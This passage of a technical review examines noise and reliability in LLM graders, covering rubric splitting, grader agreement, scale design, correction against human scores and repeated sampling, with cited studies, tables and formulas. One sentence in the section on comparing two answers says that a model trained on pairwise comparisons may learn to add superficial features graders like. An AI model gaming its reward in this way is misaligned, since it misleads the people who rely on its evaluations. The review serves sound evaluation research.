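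Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found even stronger links between criteria. Four graders scored answers to Arena-Hard prompts for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style in a single call, and most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the graders could not tell the criteria apart. That may be partly true, but a better model is likely to be both more correct and more complete, and unlike Sunkavalli, they did not remove the effect of real quality.

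Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the raw scores considerably but did not change the ranking of the models. Separate calls may therefore matter more for reporting an answer's particular strengths and weaknesses than for ranking models.

### Overall verdicts that the criteria don't explain

Some LLM rubrics, like Kahneman's procedure, have the grader score each criterion and then give an overall verdict that isn't calculated from those scores, so the verdict can fail to reflect them.

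Feuer and colleagues tested how often this happens. Their graders chose the better of two answers on each of the five criteria and then overall. The researchers used regression to predict the overall verdict from the five criterion scores, allowing for curved relationships and for criteria that matter more in combination.

| Grader | Variance in overall verdicts that the criteria leave unexplained |
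|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 90% |

The unexplained part is not necessarily noise, despite the paper's title. The prompt told the graders to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of question, so a perfectly consistent grader could weight conciseness heavily for one question and hardly at all for the next. A regression with one set of weights would count that variation as unexplained. A grader might also respond consistently to some quality that the rubric doesn't mention. Only repeated runs could distinguish these possibilities from chance. The models are also old, and newer ones may follow a rubric more closely.

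A developer who asks for criterion scores but then uses a separate overall verdict may get little benefit from splitting the grade, because the verdict may not follow from the scores. Calculating the final grade from the scores avoids this problem, but the grader then can't lower the grade for a serious fault that the rubric omits.

### Agreement between graders

The clearest evidence for splitting comes from comparing different graders. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 conversations that Brazilian users had with chatbots and collected replies to them from 16 models. Three graders from different companies (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4) scored all the replies, either with one overall score from 1 to 10 or with about 13 yes-or-no criteria written for each conversation.

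| Method | Models with the same rank | Average rank correlation | Average gap between neighbouring models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | 7 of 16 | 0.986 | 2.24 points |
| Separate criteria | 14 of 16 | 0.998 | 2.22 points |
| Separate criteria after filtering | 16 of 16 | 1.000 | 3.26 points |

The second column counts matching ranks for the two graders that differed most. The improvement from 7 to 14 came from requiring a verdict on each criterion and combining the verdicts with a formula, which is the mechanism the theory predicts. Better information can't explain the improvement, because the holistic graders also saw the list of criteria as guidance.

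The graders still disagreed about individual criteria. All three gave the same verdict in 87.6% of cases, and their disagreements in the rest largely averaged out over nearly 13,000 criteria. The improvement is also smaller than the count of matching ranks suggests, because a rank correlation of 0.986 is already very high and much of the holistic disagreement was between models next to each other in the ranking. That disagreement did affect first place, which the Gemini grader gave to Gemini 3 Pro and the other two gave to GPT-5.2.

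The step from 14 to 16 is less certain. The filters removed 35% of the criteria, including those that every model passed, those that every model failed, and those that the two best models failed and the worst one passed. The perfect agreement might not hold for new models or graders, because Malaquias Junior and colleagues chose what to remove using the same 16 models and three graders that they then used to test the result.

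The gaps between models widened mostly because removing criteria shrank the denominator of the scores. If the removed criteria had contributed nothing to the differences between models, this alone would have increased the average gap from 2.22 points to 3.41. The actual gap after filtering was 3.26.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues used one filter to address occasion noise. They had GPT-4.1 grade one model's replies three times at temperature zero and dropped any criterion on which its verdict changed. But three runs catch only the most unstable criteria. A criterion that a reply passes on 90% of runs gets three identical verdicts 73% of the time, so it would usually survive. They did not compare how much scores varied between runs under each method, so the table shows only agreement between graders.

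The study also had no human judgements to show whether the shared ranking was right. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria from three examples, one of which was its own reply, and it came first in the final ranking. It may well be the best of the 16 models, but if the criteria favoured its style, all three graders would have shared that bias and agreed more closely as a result.

A filter can also be too strict. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, analyze a rule that keeps only criteria on which all graders agree about every answer. If three graders each make independent errors on 5% of verdicts, a perfectly clear criterion has an 86% chance of unanimous verdicts on one answer, but only a 9% chance on every answer in a set of 16. With 16 answers, the rule would discard most of the good criteria, and it would discard more as the number of answers grew.

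Chen and colleagues instead estimate how often graders agree on each criterion and keep only the criteria above a threshold. On a benchmark called JudgmentBench, this raised agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. This is some evidence that filtering for consistency also improves correctness. But the criteria graders disagree on are probably harder, so part of the gain may come from grading only the easier ones.

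### Consistent grades from a bad rubric

A checklist gives every grader the same standard, including any mistakes in it. For each system, Asgari and colleagues compared six checks written by a person with twelve generated by Claude Opus. They presented each set as a list, as a paragraph and as points to score from 1 to 5.

| Checks | Correct reports passed: list | Paragraph | Scored points |
|---|---|---|---|
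| Written by a person | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Generated by a model | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

Both sets of checks caught every flawed report. The generated set also failed almost every correct report, because it required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on how to fix a weakness. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus gave nearly the same results as one another with either set. Results from the generated set also barely changed between reruns, so it would have done very well in a noise audit despite these errors. The graders all came from one company, so models from different developers might apply the same checks less consistently.

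With no criteria, the graders were too lenient instead. They passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a planted weakness, because the prompt had no instruction to check for completeness.

The format of the rubric did matter on RAGTruth, a set of answers that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to a source text. Graders passed 41% of the faithful answers when each of ten general checks had to be met separately, 75% when the same checks were written as a paragraph, and 81% when they gave a verdict without the checks. Asgari and colleagues attribute the difference to the rule for combining the checks. A grader making an overall judgment can overlook one debatable inference in a good answer, but when every check must pass, that inference can fail the whole answer.

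To find the checks responsible, they divide the blame for each wrongly failed answer equally among the checks that failed it. If two checks fail a correct report, each gets half. These shares equal the Shapley values, which game theory uses to measure each player's contribution to a joint result. A developer can calculate them from existing verdicts but must know which answers were correct.

Asking a model to improve the rubric made it worse. After four rounds of review by Opus, the human-written checks passed 6% of correct reports in one trial and 11% in another, down from 97%, mainly because Opus kept adding requirements. Revising with correct labels worked much better. After a single revision based on 36 labelled reports, the generated draft passed between 81% and 83% of correct reports, up from 5.6%, and still caught all the flawed reports it had caught before.

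### Whether split grades are closer to human ones

Graders that share a rubric can agree with each other more than with people. Rao and Callison-Burch compared their three LLM graders and a classifier-like model with human ratings on seven collections of texts. On all seven, the graders' average agreement with each other was higher than their agreement with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies, agreement was 0.66 among the graders and 0.31 with the human labels, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Giving the graders the whole rubric at once instead of one criterion at a time did not change this pattern.

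Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) directly compared holistic and split grading against human scores in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. They used four models to grade two collections of student essays, one of summaries and one of short texts generated from data. By the same kind of kappa, a plain checklist came closer to the human scores than a holistic grade in nine of the 16 combinations of model and collection, but it did worse with all four models on one of the essay collections. Scoring each trait separately did better than the holistic grade in 11 of 16. Splitting alone therefore helped somewhat more often than it hurt, but not reliably.

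In Hong and colleagues' own method, RULERS, a model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the software locks it so that the grader applies the same questions to every answer. The grader must cite passages as evidence, and a program checks them against the text. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converts the results to the human scale.

RULERS had the highest agreement with human scores in 14 of the 16 combinations. With GPT-4o-mini on ASAP 2.0, a collection of argumentative essays, its agreement was 0.71, compared with 0.46 for both the holistic grade and the plain checklist. About a third of that gap came from the human-scored examples, since fitting the holistic grades to the same examples raised their agreement to 0.54. The examples may also explain some of the rest, because the formula could use several trait scores from RULERS but only one number from the holistic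 grader.

Requiring the grader to cite evidence seems to contribute less to agreement. Without that requirement, agreement on ASAP 2.0 fell from 0.71 to 0.68, a change smaller than the margin of error, and the drops on the other three collections were also modest. The program can confirm that a cited passage exists, but a real passage may still support the verdict poorly.

Locking the checklist removes, by design, the variation in grades that would arise if a model wrote a new checklist for each run. Hong and colleagues tested stability by reordering and rewording the original rubric, and agreement with human scores generally changed less under RULERS than under methods that used the rubric directly. They ran these tests at temperature zero and did not measure how much grades changed when the same locked checklist ran twice.

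## Whether defining the scale reduces noise

Defining what each grade means can make graders agree more, but written definitions don't do this reliably. Correcting a grader's scores against answers that people have already graded is more reliable, at least for reducing level noise, but it leaves most disagreement about particular answers.

In principle, each way of defining the scale acts on a different kind of noise:

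| Method | Noise it could reduce | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describing each grade | Level noise, some stable pattern noise | Graders attach the same quality to the same grade |
| Using fewer grades | Occasion noise | Small changes of impression stay within one grade |
| Supplying a reference answer | Stable pattern noise | Graders check against one solution instead of their own |
| Comparing two answers | Level noise | A grader's severity affects both answers equally |
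| Correcting against human-graded answers | Level noise | Developers can measure a constant difference and subtract it |

### Describing the grades

Small improvements to a description seem to help a little, but careless changes can do a lot of harm. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this on reports by AI research assistants, which search the web and write long answers. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks, and the researchers compared LLM graders' verdicts with those of nine people. They measured agreement by macro F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that gives each possible verdict equal weight.

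Adding short examples to the criteria, such as the name of a relevant study, raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.04. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered agreement by 0.15 to 0.22. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the longer wording changed what the criteria meant and emphasized. If so, the graders were no longer applying the experts' standard.

Verma and colleagues compared a free-form prompt with a structured one that set a scale of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four aspects of an agent's tool use. With Qwen3-32B as the grader, the structured prompt raised agreement with their rule-based scorer by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. With QwQ-32B grading a weaker model, the gain was 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but on hard tasks the free-form prompt did 0.8 points better. The structured prompt also split the grade into separate criteria, so the gains may not come from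 defining the scale.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that graders favour grades at particular positions in the prompt's list, so the order of the list can affect scores. The bias differs between models, which adds lasting differences between graders. Presenting the list in a few random orders reduced the resulting error for most models, but it brought scores closer to human ones mainly for models with a strong bias.

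Developers can also show the grader some answers with known grades. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) tested this on 232 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. GPT-4o-mini rated each paper from 1 to 10 based on its title and abstract, and its scores averaged 2.1 points above the human reviewers'. When the model also received three similar papers with their scores, the gap grew to 2.5 points and its rank correlation with the reviewers fell from 0.42 to 0.37.

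This was a weak test because the example papers were poor anchors. Huang and Zhou used only papers whose reviewers had all given the same score, and none scored above 8. The average of the three scores also varied little between submissions, so the grader saw almost no examples from the top or bottom of the scale.

### Prompts that mean the same thing

A definition is less useful if its exact wording affects the verdict. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning and ran both 20 times on each of ten pairs of answers, using the two small OpenAI graders. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of grader and answer pair.

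That 25% probably overstates the effect of wording, because the second prompt added step-by-step instructions as well as changing the phrasing. Some pairs were also so close that two batches of 20 runs with the same prompt could have produced different majorities.

Wording can affect severity too. When Sunkavalli reworded the essay rubrics, the rank correlation between the graders' severity before and after was .89 in Portuguese but only .56 in English. So a grader that is strict under one rubric may not be strict under a paraphrase of it.

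A rule for doubtful cases can matter as much as a description of the grades. When Verma and colleagues gave graders no reference answer, their prompt made full credit the default. Changing the default to half credit raised agreement with the rule-based scorer on hard tasks by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models tested, and by at most 1 point for the three stronger ones. The weakest models made more mistakes, so the full-credit default had left more of their mistakes unpenalized.

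### The number of grades

Suppose a grader's impression of an answer varies between 68 and 72 out of 100. On a 100-point scale, the score changes from run to run, but if everything from 61 to 80 counts as one grade, the grade stays the same. If the impression varies between 78 and 82 instead, the answer moves between two grades, and each change is worth a fifth of the scale. Using fewer grades therefore concentrates occasion noise in borderline answers rather than removing all of it.

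Sharma and colleagues compared a three-grade scale (satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied) with a two-grade scale. Agreement between LLM graders and people was 0.53 to 0.57 with three grades and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell answers apart.

Much of this gain is arithmetic, because Sharma and colleagues produced the two-grade version by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removed any disagreement between those two grades. Random guessing would also score higher with fewer options, about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. The result therefore doesn't show that graders judge more accurately when a prompt offers only two grades. Merging the grades didn't change the ranking of the three research assistants.

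Graders seem to disagree mostly about partial credit. In Verma and colleagues' study, 94% to 97% of the disagreements between graders involved the half-credit grade. Removing that grade would eliminate some of these disagreements but double the size of others, because a grader that would have given half credit would have to choose between none and full.

A scale's range can affect how closely people and LLMs agree, even when it doesn't limit how precise their scores can be. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six LLMs score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They allowed fractions on every scale, so raters could be as precise on 0–5 as on 0–100. Agreement between people and LLMs was still highest on 0–5 and lowest on 0–10.

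The best scale varied between benchmarks, so 0–5 is a reasonable default but won't always be the best choice. Li and colleagues also checked whether each LLM's scores matched across scales after conversion to a common range. The scores matched well on tasks with fairly objective answers, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but much less well on MT-Bench and SummEval, where quality is more a matter of opinion. A score of 4 out of 5 is therefore not always equivalent to 8 out of 10, even from the same grader.

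### Reference answers and a benchmark's own format

Anand's main audit used one generic rubric to score every answer from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, Anand also tried the benchmark's own format, which has a different prompt template, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers by GPT-4 for maths, reasoning and coding questions. The comparison covered 38 systems, 33 questions and eight graders common to both formats.

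With 30 questions, it took 18 graders using the generic rubric to rank systems with a reliability of 0.8, but only three using the benchmark's own format. The highest reliability a single grader could reach was 0.62 with the generic rubric and 0.80 with the benchmark's format.

The published figures imply that most of the improvement came from graders separating good systems from bad ones more widely, rather than from a large drop in disagreement. On a common scale of 0 to 5, the variance between systems roughly doubled, from 0.045 to 0.089 squared points, while system-by-grader variance fell only from 0.027 to 0.022.

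Reference answers could produce this effect by exposing wrong answers that graders would otherwise have passed. But Anand changed the template, scale and references together, so we can't tell from the experiment which change mattered. All eight graders also saw the same references, so any mistakes in the references would have pushed the graders in the same direction, making the results look more reliable without making them more correct.

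Verma and colleagues tested the effect of reference answers alone by showing graders the correct sequence of tool calls. This brought QwQ-32B closer to the rule-based scorer but lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The latter two graders penalised sequences that differed from the reference but would have worked equally well. Gemini did no worse with a reference from an unrelated task than with the correct one, which suggests that the mere presence of a reference changed how it graded.

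References also reduced how often the graders' verdicts matched, from 93% to 79%. That drop isn't a good reason to leave references out, because Verma and colleagues attribute the 93% to the prompt's full-credit default. Graders who give nearly every answer full marks will usually agree, whether or not the answers deserve them.

### Comparing two answers

When graders only choose the better of two answers, they don't have to interpret a 7 the same way. Anand had four graders compare answers from 11 systems with GPT-4o-mini's answers to the same questions. The variance between systems was about 70 times as large as the system-by-grader variance, whereas under the generic rubric it was less than twice as large. The 11 systems differed widely in ability, but the ratio was still between 20 and 40 after Anand removed the oldest models.

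Comparing two answers introduces an error that scoring them one at a time doesn't have, because the order of the answers affects the result. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answers came first than when the same answers came second, and for one system the difference was 25 points. The 8.6-point difference is larger than the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected, which was 7.0 points. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results balances out the advantage of coming first, but it doubles the number of comparisons.

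Single comparisons can also be unstable when the answers are close. In Yagubyan's experiment, where verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time, the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one grader and 0.36 for the other. The graders could declare a tie but often picked a winner, which Yagubyan argues exaggerates weak or non-existent differences.

Scoring each answer separately would not have identified the better one reliably either. An individual score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, so the gap between two single scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.85 (0.60 × √2), more than twice the average gap for either grader. Unlike a bare preference, though, scores give the size of the margin, so a near-tie appears as a small gap.

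Anand's and Yagubyan's results are compatible. Anand's graders agreed on which systems were better after many comparisons between systems of varied ability, while Yagubyan's graders gave inconsistent verdicts on individual pairs chosen to be close.

However, comparisons may be easier to manipulate than absolute scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave lower-quality answers superficial features that graders like. Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. A model trained on comparisons may therefore learn to add such features instead of improving its answers.

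Comparing answers also doesn't necessarily rank them more accurately. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini compare pairs of ICLR papers and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players based on their wins and losses. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.41 with human scores, compared with 0.42 for direct scoring.

Huang and Zhou tested direct scoring and the comparisons on all 11,513 scored submissions, setting each method's pass mark so that it rejected the right proportion. Direct scoring agreed slightly better with the reviewers' decisions (a kappa of 0.11, against 0.08 for the comparisons' Elo ratings) and used about a quarter as many calls. In an earlier test with a pass mark of 6, direct scoring had rejected only 4% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while the Elo ratings had rejected 66%. Direct scoring rejected so few because nearly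 all of its scores were above 6, not because it ordered the papers badly.

Both figures are poor compared with the 0.34 that a single human reviewer reached. Still, the comparisons had mainly corrected where the scores sat on the scale, and developers can do that more cheaply by moving the pass mark, if they know what proportion should fail.

### Correcting scores against human-graded answers

The simplest correction has two steps. The developer has the grader score some answers that people have already graded and finds the average difference. They then subtract that difference from all the grader's later scores. Sunkavalli tested this on the ENEM essays, which are marked out of 1,000, using different essays to estimate the difference and to measure the remaining error:

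| Human-graded essays used | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 points |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Ten essays achieve most of the possible improvement. If the differences between the grader's scores and human scores have a standard deviation of *e*, an average of *n* of them has an error of *e* ÷ √*n*. The total error after correction is therefore:

error = *e* × √(1 + 1 ÷ *n*)

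Setting *e* at 159 points gives 167, 162 and 160 for the three sample sizes, which match the table. Even an unlimited supply of human-graded essays would leave an error of about 159 points.

That remainder includes each grader's disagreement with people over particular essays, which a constant correction can't remove. It also includes noise in the human scores, so it would not be zero even for a perfect grader. Stretching or compressing the grader's scale as well as shifting it reduced the error to 154 points, but with so few essays this was not clearly different from shifting alone. A more flexible method, matching the whole distribution of scores, did worse, at 178, because it fitted quirks of the small sample.

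Developers have to repeat the correction whenever the model changes. Correcting each version separately with 100 essays reduced the false 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to almost nothing on average, and to within 13 points in 95% of trials.

Re-scoring 20 of the same essays under the old and new versions would have detected four of Sunkavalli's five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Sunkavalli planned these tests after seeing the main results, so they are more exploratory than the rest of the audit.

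### Stable scores that people disagree with

A carefully described scale can produce scores that rarely change between runs but still don't match human scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score each of 300 answers three times from 0 to 100, with guidance for each of five bands. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%.

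Their correlations with the average scores of nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340. The people's scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlations. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high overall.

Tiwari didn't test the graders without the described bands, so the study can't show whether the bands made them more consistent. The graders are also much weaker than current ones. The study does show that an auditor who only repeated the calls would have thought both graders were excellent.

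Detailed instructions can make different graders agree on wrong answers. Rhodes asked four models which compliance requirements a fixed computer check could settle, and also gave them a longer rubric with a decision procedure and worked examples. With the longer rubric, the proportion of requirements on which the models disagreed fell by 31 percentage points for the EU AI Act and by 20 points for guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers.

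For 71 requirements, the models disagreed under the shorter rubric but were unanimous under the longer one. Their unanimous verdicts were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for their majority vote under the shorter rubric. However, answering every time that a check was enough would have been right 74.6% of the time.

The choice of worked examples also mattered. When Rhodes used eight different but equally correct examples, the models were unanimous on a partly different set of requirements, and 75.9% of those unanimous verdicts were right. All these percentages are approximate because a language model supplied the answers that Rhodes treated as correct.

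Rhodes compares the result to psychiatry, which adopted more specific diagnostic criteria and, in Rhodes's view, gained agreement but not validity. However, in the field trials for DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, repeat assessments of the same patients still agreed poorly for some diagnoses. Criteria can list the symptoms that count, but a clinician has to decide whether a patient's symptom is severe enough.

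### Answers with more than one reasonable grade

Some disagreement remains because the instructions allow more than one grade. A comment may be toxic if the writer meant it seriously and harmless if it was a joke between friends. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, and argue that making raters choose one verdict hides it.

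Suppose raters must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a comment is toxic. If half think it clearly is and half think it clearly isn't, they split evenly. They also split evenly if every rater thinks both answers are reasonable and picks one at random, although nobody disagrees about the comment. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no number of forced-choice ratings can distinguish such cases unless researchers tell raters what to do when both answers seem reasonable.

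The alternative to forcing a single rating is to ask for every rating that could reasonably apply. On one toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight graders and Mistral Small seventh under forced choices, but Mistral Small ranked first when Guerdan and colleagues allowed several ratings. Across 11 tasks, using forced choices to select graders led to picks that performed up to 31% worse. They measured performance by their own multiple-rating standard, so the size of the loss depends on accepting that standard.

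A grader that changes its verdict on such a comment between runs may therefore not have made a mistake on either run. A developer can let the grader answer "either", or write a rule that decides the verdict, such as treating a comment as toxic if any reasonable reading of it is toxic. That rule should make verdicts more consistent and may suit a cautious content filter, but it would inflate the result in a study of how often a chatbot offends people.

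## What repeated sampling of one grader removes

Running a grader several times and combining the results reduces occasion noise. It doesn't change the grader's severity or lasting preferences, which are the same on every run. Repetition therefore makes grades more repeatable without necessarily making them more accurate. It helps least with graders whose verdicts rarely change, since their runs tend to repeat the same mistakes.

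### Two guesses from one person

People benefit from repetition too, within similar limits. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then, without warning, asked them for a second, different guess. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, an effect known as the crowd within. That average was as accurate as the average of guesses from 1.11 different people when the second guess came immediately, and from 1.32 people when it came three weeks later.

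Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with students in Leuven and registered their methods in advance. Averaging cut the squared error of the first guess by 8% among the 471 students who guessed again at once, and by 10% among the 140 who waited three weeks. The benefit of averaging is therefore fairly secure, but the benefit of waiting is less certain. In the original study, the delay clearly increased averaging's gain over the first guess but not over the second, while in the replication it clearly increased only the gain over the second.

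The limit on this benefit comes from a standard formula, which Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies to many kinds of repeated judgement. If *k* judgements have errors with a correlation of *r*, then:

variance of the average = variance of one judgement × [*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*]

The same bracket appeared in the formula for checklist criteria. If two guesses from one person are worth 1.11 guesses from different people, the implied correlation is about 0.80. If they are worth 1.32, it is about 0.52. At a correlation of 0.80, the bracket can't fall below 0.80, so an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be worth only 1.25 from different people. *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd*, a later study of the effect, describes an earlier experiment that fits this limit, in which five guesses from one person did no better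 than two.

The effect also appears in tasks closer to grading. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, 113 people made the same face-matching decisions three times on a six-point scale, and averaging each person's answers improved performance.

Waiting may help people because they partly forget their first answer. An LLM grader doesn't need the delay, because each fresh call runs without access to earlier results. But every call uses the same model, with the same training and the same prompt, so the errors can still be almost perfectly correlated.

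### Averaging scores

With *k* runs of one grader, the variance model becomes:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise² ÷ *k*

In the earlier worked example, the three variances were 0.36, 0.49 and 0.25 squared points. Only the last one shrinks:

| Runs averaged | Standard deviation between repeats of the average | Total noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
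| 5 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.92 |

Ten runs make the score about three times as repeatable but reduce total noise by only 11%. Three runs already remove two-thirds of the variance that repetition can remove.

Real essay scores behave much the same way. Based on Sunkavalli's estimated variance components for the ENEM essays, the total noise of a single run is 98 points out of 1,000. Averaging three runs would reduce it to 92, and no number of runs would bring it below 88.

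Averaging is more useful when a developer wants to know which of two similar answers a particular grader prefers. In Yagubyan's experiment, single scores varied so much that it would take about 21 runs per answer to distinguish one grader's average gap of 0.36 points from zero with 95% confidence, and about 77 to do the same for the other grader's gap of 0.19.

### Majority votes

For pass-or-fail verdicts, developers usually take the most common result of an odd number of runs. If each run gives the grader's usual verdict with probability *q*, independently, three runs produce that verdict whenever at least two of them do:

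probability = *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*)

At *q* = 0.86 this comes to 0.95, so three runs cut the share of unusual verdicts from 14% to 5%. The number of runs needed rises steeply as an answer gets closer to the borderline:

| Runs that give the usual verdict | Runs needed for the majority to match it 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 70% | about 15 |
| 60% | about 65 |
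| 55% | about 270 |

Yagubyan drew random subsets from each comparison's 50 runs to measure how often a smaller sample gives the same majority as the full set. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time on average. The majority of three runs matched it about 90% of the time, that of 11 runs 95% and that of 20 runs 97%.

Three runs did worse than the 95% calculated above because the 86.6% is an average over comparisons that differ widely in how consistently they are graded. Suppose the grader reaches its usual verdict on 97% of runs for half of the comparisons and on 76% for the other half. A single run then matches the usual verdict 86.5% of the time, but the majority of three runs matches it only 93% of the time, because extra runs can add almost nothing on the easy comparisons and help only slowly on the hard ones.

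The actual comparisons differed at least as much in how many runs they needed. The 14 steadier ones reached 95% with three runs. The 15 less steady ones needed 15 runs to reach 90% and did not reach 95% even with 50. The paper's abstract gives 15 runs as the requirement for unstable questions but omits that this is for the 90% target. With a fixed number of repeats, clear cases therefore get more runs than they need, while borderline ones remain unsettled.

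Some of those comparisons might never settle, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers, and a grader that favours whichever answer comes first would keep splitting its votes between them.

This experiment used the grader's own majority verdict over 50 runs as its reference, not the correct answer. Verdicts that differ from the majority, which Yagubyan calls "incorrect", are wrong only if the majority is right.

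### Why steady graders gain least

Yang and colleagues tested repeated votes from the same grader on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer is known to be better but the other is designed to mislead the grader. They sampled the votes at a temperature of 0.7. Errors were highly correlated between votes, at 0.94 to 0.97 for four Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax releases. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 0.463 with one vote to 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five.

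That example doesn't show that correlated errors kept voting from improving accuracy, because this grader was wrong more often than right. Even if its votes had been independent, voting would have lowered its accuracy, to 0.44 with three votes and 0.43 with five. The statistical model that Yang and colleagues fitted to all of the repeated votes provides better evidence.

The model gives each item its own probability *q* that a run will be right. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, which depends on the grader's single-run accuracy *p* and the error correlation *r*:

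*q* ~ Beta(*ps*, (1 − *p*)*s*), where *s* = 1 ÷ *r* − 1

When *r* is close to 1, nearly every *q* is close to 0 or 1, so the grader gets nearly every item either right on almost every run or wrong on almost every run. When *r* is close to 0, every item has about the same chance of a correct verdict. The accuracy of a majority vote is the probability that more than half the votes are right, averaged over the distribution of *q*. Statisticians call this a beta-binomial model.

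On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent votes missed the observed accuracy by a median of 0.078. The beta-binomial predictions missed by 0.008. On PandaLM, a broader set of 894 pairs, the median errors were 0.093 and 0.004. The formula gives these results for five votes:

| Accuracy of one vote | Error correlation | Five votes, if independent | Five votes, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
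| 0.463 (smallest Qwen3 model) | 0.95 | 0.431 | 0.463 |
| 0.678 (largest Qwen3 model) | 0.95 | 0.807 | 0.678 |
| 0.800 (invented example) | 0.70 | 0.942 | 0.807 |

The second row shows how much correlated errors reduce the accuracy gained from voting. Five independent votes would have raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, but with an error correlation of 0.95 they add almost nothing. Even at 0.70, roughly the MiniMax level, the gain is under one point.

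A high error correlation may sound like a separate fault, but for a given accuracy it is the same fact as a low run-to-run variance. On an item with probability *q*, one run is right and another wrong with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Averaging over items gives 2 × (*p* − *p*² − variance of *q*). The error correlation is the variance of *q* divided by *p*(1 − *p*), so:

chance that two runs differ in correctness = 2(1 − *r*)*p*(1 − *p*)

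With *p* at 0.463 and *r* at about 0.95, the smallest Qwen3 model gives two different verdicts on about 2.5% of pairs, so extra votes can change very little.

The disagreement between two runs also limits how much voting can change accuracy. On any item, a majority vote can change the chance of a correct verdict by at most *q* or 1 − *q*, whichever is smaller. This is never more than 2*q*(1 − *q*), the chance that two runs disagree. If 2.5% of a grader's two-way verdicts change between two runs, no number of votes will change its accuracy by more than about 2.5 percentage points. The 1.9-point rise that Yang and colleagues observed is within this limit.

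The same calculation works for current graders. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent identical prompts twice to five LLM graders released in 2026. Each prompt asked which of two answers was better, and the researchers compared the verdicts with the preferences recorded in public datasets. The last column below follows from the formula above:

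| Grader | Accuracy | Verdicts that changed on the second run | Implied error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76% | 1.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 3.0% | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80% | 3.6% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 8.9% | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72% | 9.3% | 0.77 |

Voting could change GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy by at most about two percentage points, so repeated sampling can't remove most of its 24% disagreement with the recorded preferences. Some of that disagreement may not be grader error, since Lukassen and colleagues note that some rejected answers may be as good as the chosen ones.

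### When repetition makes grades more accurate

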